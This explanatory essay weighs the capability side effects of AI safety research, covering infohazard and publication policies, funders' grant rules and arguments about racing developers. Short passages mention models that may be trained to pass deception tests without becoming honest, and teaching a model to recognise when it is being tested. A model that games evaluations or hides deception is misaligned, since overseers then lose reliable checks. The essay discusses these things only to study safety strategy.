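Conjecture, an AI alignment company, wrote more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that could speed up the development of advanced AI. Staff could share a secret project only with named individuals, and a private one only with named groups. The rules even covered Conjecture's interest in a known technique for faster training, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

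The company limited access because secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person has a probability *p* of keeping every secret, and people act independently, the chance that *n* people all do so is *p*ⁿ. If each person is 95% reliable, the chance is 77% with five people and 21% with 30.

Conjecture deliberately made it difficult to publish private work, requiring agreement from every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Each additional member makes unanimous agreement less likely, just as each makes a leak more likely. If each of five members independently had a 90% chance of recognising that a finding was worth publishing, all five would approve it only 59% of the time. The policy was therefore likely to keep some useful safety research secret. It also restricted only what staff shared, so Conjecture could still use a secret technique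 to build more capable models.

### The debate over interpretability

In 2023, safety researchers began to argue about whether to publish interpretability research. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the argument was started in part by the H3 paper, which drew on the discovery of induction heads.

In a post that year, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan set out the case for publishing. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on one another's work. Newcomers can't learn from documents that circulate only among established researchers, and they need their own publications to get jobs. Academic papers draw other scientists into the field. Researchers also check and explain their results more carefully when they know others will read them.

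Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case in which making a network more interpretable had also made it more capable, and of only two capabilities papers that interpretability had motivated. But this didn't reassure them much, because interpretability might not yet have been good enough to do much for anything, including capabilities. They also expected a few findings to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm shouldn't assume that a major one will be harmless.

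They recommended matching the audience to the risk. Researchers could first share a foundational insight with a small trusted group, then decide whether to post it on a specialist forum, release it as a paper or present it at a conference. They thought publishing another example of a known mechanism carried very little risk, and that detection methods such as probes seemed safer to publish than insights that could change how developers design or train models.

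The researchers consulted disagreed about what to publish. One wanted to publish almost all interpretability research. Another thought that anyone who understood models well enough to align them could probably also make them much more capable, and wanted confidentiality agreements in place before that happened. Stephen Casper argued that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. Neel Nanda similarly cared more about which research people chose than about what they published, and worried that too much caution would paralyse newcomers.

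A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* argued that publication helps interpretability more because so few people work on it. Suppose interpretability has 100 researchers, capabilities has 10,000, and a paper saves each field ten years of one person's work. That is 10% of a year's work for interpretability and 0.1% for capabilities. The argument assumes that the paper saves each field the same total amount of work. If it instead makes every researcher in both fields 1% more productive, both fields speed up by 1%, and capabilities gains more work in total.

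Another argument in the same discussion is that a single theoretical insight might still be useful if kept secret, but software tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. The person who made this argument would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for good tools that let everyone look inside their models. If a year's delay reduces the risk by one percentage point, those tools would have to reduce it by more than half a point, ten times as much as the finding in the first example.

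### What frontier developers publish and hold back

Frontier developers have continued to publish safety research that their rivals can use. Examples include Anthropic's 2025 report on its filters, DeepSeek's 2025 account of training R1, and Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment with automated alignment researchers.

It is harder to know what developers hold back. *What organizations other than Conjecture have esp public*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that it doesn't consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. The company says it weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and formally reviews difficult cases.

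Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in autumn 2026 are consistent with that. People preparing for more capable systems had reason to want the redacted evidence, but Anthropic said it gave more weight to the risk of speeding up other developers.

Redactions like these don't reveal a company's motives, because a developer worried about an AI race and a developer protecting its profits would both withhold a method that helps rivals. They should differ more over findings that would make rivals' products safer but not more capable. A developer that cares mainly about risk would publish such a finding, while one that cares mainly about profit might keep it as a selling point. Outsiders can't tell how often companies withhold these findings, because they can't count what is never disclosed.

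### Sharing between rival states

Full publication makes a finding available to every country, so governments need to decide separately whether to cooperate with rivals only on unpublished work, such as confidential methods and joint projects. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks of such cooperation: it could advance the global frontier, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity for sabotage.

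| Area | Effect on capabilities | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Usually small, if it only confirms what the developer already knows | Inspectors may learn about security systems, or a rival may build in a way to cheat |
| Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Little, because they record existing knowledge | A state may shape the rules to favour its own companies |
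| Infrastructure, such as shared computing power and research software | Possible, because people can use it for many purposes | Tampering and misuse |

Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Evaluating whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, for example, may require secret knowledge about those weapons. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas, and they don't try to measure the benefits of cooperating in any area.

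The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, first published in 2025, agrees about verification and standards but also favours cooperation on some risk evaluations. The two positions are compatible if countries share general testing methods but keep the questions about weapons secret.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. An AI safety method that works only as part of a better training process would be much harder to share without also revealing that process.

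In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. An incident channel can be useful even if neither country shares its research, because a country can describe what happened without explaining how to build the system involved. A detailed warning about an AI attack would still reveal something about the attacking model's capabilities.

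### Between secrecy and full publication

| Option | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Users of any system whose developer adopts the method | Careless developers can use the capability content alone |
| Delay | People at risk from the capability content, until release | Other developers' systems go without the method for longer |
| Trusted intermediary | Confidential details, while others receive the conclusions | Others can't check the evidence for themselves |
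| Selective disclosure | Users of systems whose developers receive the safety content | Others may work out the missing part |

Delay alone doesn't make publication worthwhile if the harm exceeds the benefit. In the invented example, waiting a year would reduce both by a fifth. Delay helps more if the discoverer uses the time well, for example to investigate what else the finding makes possible or to help careful developers install the safeguard before others learn how it works.

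An intermediary is more useful for sharing a conclusion than a method. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's research had accelerated without publishing all the evidence. But a rival that wants to install a new safeguard needs to know how to build it, and an intermediary that passes on the instructions has disclosed the method. Each recipient also makes a leak more likely.

Selective disclosure can mean sharing a whole finding with some groups or publishing only part of it. Suppose the developer in the example publishes the safeguard but withholds the details that speed up training. The chance of adoption falls from 40% to 30%, and the acceleration falls by three-quarters. The benefit is then 15 thousandths of a percentage point and the harm about 5, a much better balance than with full publication. If rivals quickly work out the missing details, however, the harm returns to 19 and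 outweighs the benefit.

Withholding details can also keep safety research useful. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that if researchers publish all their best tests for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests without making the models honest. They recommend keeping some tests in reserve. A researcher could publish the results of such a test and let a trusted evaluator check the method, while keeping the questions from anyone who trains models.

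## How funders choose when safety work has capability side effects

Funders can address capability side effects before there are results to publish, by choosing which projects to fund. The main funders' written rules deal with these side effects in different ways, mostly indirectly.

### What the rules say

The closest thing to a ban comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. NSF ran its $20 million call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), with the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money. The call excluded research that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks. Under this rule, NSF could fund a new way of detecting unfamiliar images, but not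 a larger image model that makes fewer mistakes.

*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a LessWrong announcement of the call, said that research with high capabilities externalities was explicitly out of scope. One reader objected that the wording was narrower, and this seems right. The clause concerns how a project improves safety, regardless of its other effects. A project that studied a model's inner workings to find unexpected behaviour would qualify even if its findings later helped engineers more than safety researchers. NSF also invited methods for improving performance by changing a system's internal logic, where safety required it. It later announced $10.9 million of awards under the programme.

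Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, set different conditions for different topics. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, and a separate guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), explained what it wanted in each. People studying jailbreaks and unintended misbehaviour had to look for cases in which a model competently pursues a goal its developer tried to forbid. Hallucinations and honest mistakes didn't count, because Open Philanthropy expected them to become rarer as models became more capable. Researchers training models to do more of their reasoning in readable text had to go beyond what companies already had reason to do.

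The same guide welcomed some work with obvious uses for capabilities. It asked for ways to use a model's internal activity to bring out its full abilities during testing, and noted that strong versions of these methods could make models more capable after training.

The UK government's AISI runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropists. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, according to UK AISI. UK AISI's *How to apply* (2025) lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. None of them concerns whether a project would advance capabilities. Some funders in the coalition, which includes Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, may consider this anyway, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each member to use its own criteria. Companies can apply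 for grants, and private investors offer venture capital for commercial alignment products, so the fund doesn't avoid work that could make money.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the fund chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. This criterion tests whether other safety researchers neglect a topic, not whether companies would pay for the work. For its smaller Challenge Fund, AISI comes closer to testing the latter by asking applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

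The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports independent alignment researchers among others, has relied more on judgement. In 2023, one of its managers said they watched for capability side effects but weighed them against other considerations. The manager told a worried donor that someone with good judgement who cared only about avoiding such effects could probably avoid them better than the fund did. The fund also hadn't kept good records of grants that turned out badly.

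ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm, which backs many start-ups and hopes to profit from the few that succeed. The comparison leaves out the harm a grant can do if it speeds up dangerous capabilities. That harm can be far out of proportion to the grant's size, whereas investors in a failed start-up lose only what they put in.

### Three policies

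These rules draw on three simpler policies: avoid all capability side effects, accept them when the safety gain is larger, or fund only what developers wouldn't pay for themselves. Suppose a funder has five proposals that cost the same. With invented numbers, if *S* is the safety gain, *H* the harm from added capabilities and *p* the chance that a developer would do the work anyway, then

value of the grant = (1 − *p*)(*S* − *H*)

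This leaves aside what the developer does with any money it saves.

| Proposal | *S* | *H* | *p* | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether dangerous knowledge is really gone | 3 | 0 | 10% | +2.7 |
| Filters against jailbreaks | 5 | 0 | 90% | +0.5 |
| Training agents to follow instructions | 8 | 2 | 90% | +0.6 |
| Basic research on models' inner workings | 6 | 2 | 20% | +3.2 |
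| Teaching a model to recognise tests, in order to study it | 1 | 3 | 10% | −1.8 |

If each funder can afford two grants, a funder that avoids all side effects chooses the knowledge tests and the filters, which are worth 3.2 together. A funder that looks for the largest net safety gain chooses the agents and the filters, but these grants are worth only 1.1 because developers would probably have done both projects anyway. A funder that looks for the best safety work developers would neglect chooses the inner workings and the knowledge tests, which are worth 5.9. With money for a third grant, this last funder would also fund the only harmful proposal.

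A strict rule against any capability side effects leaves a funder less room to talk itself into a project it likes, because general capabilities are easier to measure than safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika want more cautious researchers to follow such a rule. It also takes relatively little information to apply, since a researcher can test a model's general abilities before and after using a method.

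Critics worry that the rule would exclude the most useful work. In one online exchange, a critic argued that any robustness research good enough to improve real systems also makes products more valuable. The critic said the same of honesty research, because confident false statements were keeping companies from using AI in many applications. A defender of the rule distinguished commercial value from general capabilities, and was concerned with abilities such as reasoning and planning, which help with almost any task. Safer systems might bring dangerous AI sooner by encouraging deployment, but the defender thought this effect was very small compared with that of direct capabilities work. A rule strict enough to forbid work over so small an effect would also forbid public discussion of AI risk, which attracts attention and investment.

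The two were arguing about different rules. A ban on anything that makes AI more valuable would exclude most safety work that companies might use, while a ban on improving general abilities would still allow most work on robustness and honesty.

They also disagreed about interpretability. The critic thought its side effects were often far from zero, while the defender couldn't name a leading model that it had made more accurate. H3, a design inspired partly by induction heads, is some evidence for the critic, though it has had no measured effect on frontier models. It also shows that the rule can fail when a capability gain comes from other researchers using a discovery, since a test of the original model would have found no gain from discovering induction heads. The rule can also fail by rejecting a safeguard that careless developers would adopt only because it improved their product.

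**A funder can accept side effects when the safety gain is larger.** This policy directly targets total risk, which is what matters. It could have justified funding early work on RLHF, which a strict rule might have excluded. But it requires the funder to weigh safety against acceleration, and Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on the amounts when they tried. It can also make a funder too confident. A reader of a 2026 post about Coefficient Giving called the organization's past grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. The reader didn't estimate how much harm the grant did, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the money.

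Making many grants reduces the risk of doing harm overall, but only if their results are independent. The Long-Term Future Fund manager doubted that any attempt to improve the long-term future could have more than a 60% or 70% chance of doing good. If each of 100 equally important grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, and their results are independent, the chance that the total is positive is about 97%. If all 100 depend on whether the same view of AI is correct, the chance is still 60%. One very harmful grant could also outweigh all the good ones.

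Funders may not have time for careful comparisons. According to the post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expected to distribute about $1 billion from Good Ventures for AI work in 2026, and a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. If the average grant were $1 million, the new grantmaker would have less than two weeks for each.

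One option is to fund only what developers wouldn't, since a charity's money goes furthest where nobody else is paying. In the earlier three-project example, this policy would have supported project A, which no developer would fund. But developers also reject some projects for being useless or dangerous, so a funder still has to check that the work is worth doing.

The policy can also lead funders to reject good work. Suppose a company would pay to develop a way to make models more honest, then keep it secret as a selling point. A grant to a university would make the same method available to every developer, but a funder following the policy would refuse the grant because the work was going to happen anyway. The funder should instead consider whether the public would benefit without the grant.

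To apply this policy, a funder has to know what companies would do without its grant, and companies keep many of their plans private. For its work on readable reasoning, Open Philanthropy suggested that researchers could compare their method with a public model that already reasons at length, such as DeepSeek's R1. The comparison shows whether a project goes beyond published work, but not whether it goes beyond what companies are doing in secret.

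### Crowding out

A grant crowds out private spending when it pays for work a developer would otherwise have done. This can happen even when the grant goes to someone else. If a university team publishes the method, the developer can copy it and spend the savings on something else.

If *F* is the value of that other use, the full effect of the grant is

(1 − *p*)(*S* − *H*) + *pF*

The grant for training agents to follow instructions was worth 0.6 before counting the money it saves the developer. If the developer spends that money on capabilities research that does 2 units of harm, the total becomes 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2. If it spends the money on other safety research worth 3, the total is 0.6 + 2.7 = 3.3. The funder's choice could therefore depend more on how the developer spends the savings than on the project itself.

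If a company sets a fixed budget for its safety team, the team will probably spend any savings on its next safety project. If safety competes for money with everything else the company does, most of the savings may go elsewhere. A company that divided an extra $1 million the way Anthropic divided its research computing power in one week of July 2026 would spend about $60,000 of it on safety, though that week is a poor guide to what a company would do with extra money.

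AISI's condition for its Challenge Fund addresses crowding out directly, but applicants have a strong incentive to say that their work wouldn't happen without a grant. Funders can also ask companies to share the cost, as the Alignment Project does, but a company's contribution adds little if the company would have spent that money on safety anyway.

Grants also affect where people work. Another manager of the Long-Term Future Fund argued that a lack of money for independent research was probably leading more people to join Anthropic. The manager knew of people applying to the company's capabilities teams because they wanted a secure job close to safety work and could find nothing else. A grant that kept such a person out of capabilities research would have a benefit that the formula leaves out.

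### The argument that safety research makes catastrophe more likely

Some critics think the main danger is not that safety research improves models but that it changes which developer leads. An argument published in 2026 has four premises:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious developers, which follow stricter safety standards, improve their AI more slowly than reckless ones.
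3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious developers will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than reckless ones will.

On this view, each new safeguard slows cautious developers. Reckless developers move ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to build even better ones. With fewer new safeguards, the cautious developers would stay close enough to take the lead through luck or a breakthrough. Without regulation, safety research could therefore leave a more reckless company in the lead than if the research had not been done.

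The author considers the second premise the weakest. Safety checks use computing power, and a model that fails them may need retraining. Cautious companies may also turn down profitable contracts. The author cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense and the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, which kept federal contractors from using its products. But this example concerns a company's choice of customers rather than the cost of adopting a research result.

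The premise fails when the alignment tax is negative. RLHF made OpenAI's model more useful to customers, so a company that refused to use it would have been at a disadvantage. Reckless companies also want better products, so the fourth premise fails for such methods too. These methods may still do harm by speeding up every company, but they don't help reckless companies overtake cautious ones.

Whether safeguards slow or speed up a developer's progress can determine who leads. Suppose a cautious developer and a reckless one start level, and the reckless one's models improve by 40% a year. If safeguards reduce the cautious developer's rate to 36%, it will be about 8% behind after three years, but if they raise its rate to 44%, it will be about 9% ahead. If the first premise holds, either gap would be larger.

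Many safeguards add costs, as Anthropic's filters did, but research can reduce those costs. If a cautious developer would insist on filters anyway, making them cheaper to run would help it keep up with competitors. The argument applies best to research that shows a need for more safeguards, and much less to research that makes existing safeguards easier to use.

The first premise is plausible, and METR's finding that AI had helped Anthropic improve its models faster supports it. But rivals also copy one another, and the author accepts that the leading companies still have similar capabilities despite their different safety standards. The third premise is nearly true by definition.

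As for the fourth, cautious companies may stop adopting safeguards before they fall behind. Anthropic, for example, has already weakened its pledge to pause. This is bad for safety, but it isn't the outcome the argument predicts.

Even if all four premises are true, safety research could still reduce total risk. Suppose a cautious company has a 60% chance of leading, and a reckless one leads otherwise. The cautious company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it led, and the reckless one 20%, so the total risk is 14%. If research cuts the cautious company's risk to 6% but also makes it less likely to lead, total risk still falls as long as its chance of leading stays above about 43%.

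| Chance that a cautious company leads | Total risk after the research |
|---|---|
| 60% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 13.0% |
| 43% | 14.0% |
| 40% | 14.4% |

In this example, the research does harm overall only if it reduces the cautious company's chance of leading from 60% to below about 43%. The argument gives no reason to expect such a large effect from most research.

Direct side effects on capabilities may be smaller than critics fear. A Long-Term Future Fund manager thought that most capability advances by people connected with AI safety had come from deliberate capabilities work, and named one exception, applied research on RLHF. The manager also guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that contributes to it by accident, so ten safety researchers would advance capabilities about as much as one person working on them deliberately. The guess excluded foundational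 work, which is a large exception because it includes discoveries like induction heads.

### The argument against safety work inside leading companies

A 2024 argument against safety researchers working for the companies that build the most capable models starts from the claim that nobody can make such general systems safe as fast as companies are scaling them up. If so, safety teams do little to improve safety but make their employers look responsible. Customers, investors and regulators, who might otherwise have restricted these companies, then let them continue.

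A critic replied that if safety research didn't work, its benefit would be close to zero but not negative. The argument's defender agreed, except that it would waste researchers' time, and said that the harm came from the gap between perceived and actual safety. The critic accepted that this would follow if safety teams improved a company's image much more than its safety, but doubted that they did. The critic thought that imperfect methods might work long enough to get important safety research out of AI systems, and that people worried about large risks might influence a company's plans and make it take warning signs more seriously. A team that monitored dangerous capabilities could also make the company look less safe by reporting what it found. The defender answered that such a team is also good marketing, because it suggests that the company's systems are very powerful.

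OpenAI cancelled a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own safety tests and publicly acknowledged the problem, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But OpenAI then made following directions a selling point of the replacement, so the same work may have helped its image.

The argument also gives funders little reason to avoid safety research in general. It is weakest when applied to independent researchers who look for faults in companies' models, since their findings can correct a false impression of safety.

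### Funding policy alongside research

The 2026 argument calls for funders to spend more on lobbying, advocacy and policy, ideally without cutting research budgets, but by moving money from research if necessary. If an enforced safety floor required every developer to use a safeguard, reckless developers could no longer gain an advantage by leaving it out.

Policy also depends on research, because a government can't usefully require a safeguard that nobody has invented, and it needs tests to check whether companies comply. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* points out that many proposed rules depend on knowing what AI systems can do. For example, a company might promise to pause training if its model shows a certain dangerous ability, but the promise means little without a reliable test for that ability. Such tests may also help developers improve their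 models, so research funded for the sake of policy can still have capability side effects.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for work on AI governance until January 2026. A summary of an earlier Open Philanthropy governance call lists a project's risks, its cost-effectiveness and the applicant's strategic judgement among the criteria.

Funders with money for both must still choose, because grantmakers' time is scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving now spends more of that time looking for people to start new organisations. The projects it wants include a scorecard of AI companies, more independent auditors, and technology for checking that parties keep their agreements. Companies have little reason to pay for a scorecard that might embarrass them. It wouldn't make anyone's models more capable, so even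 a funder that avoided all capability side effects could support it.

How funders should split money between research and policy also depends on why a danger remains. If existing methods would be enough, as Casper and colleagues found for many recent incidents, paying to get them used will probably do more good than paying to invent new ones. If nobody yet knows how to detect or fix a failure, research has to come first.
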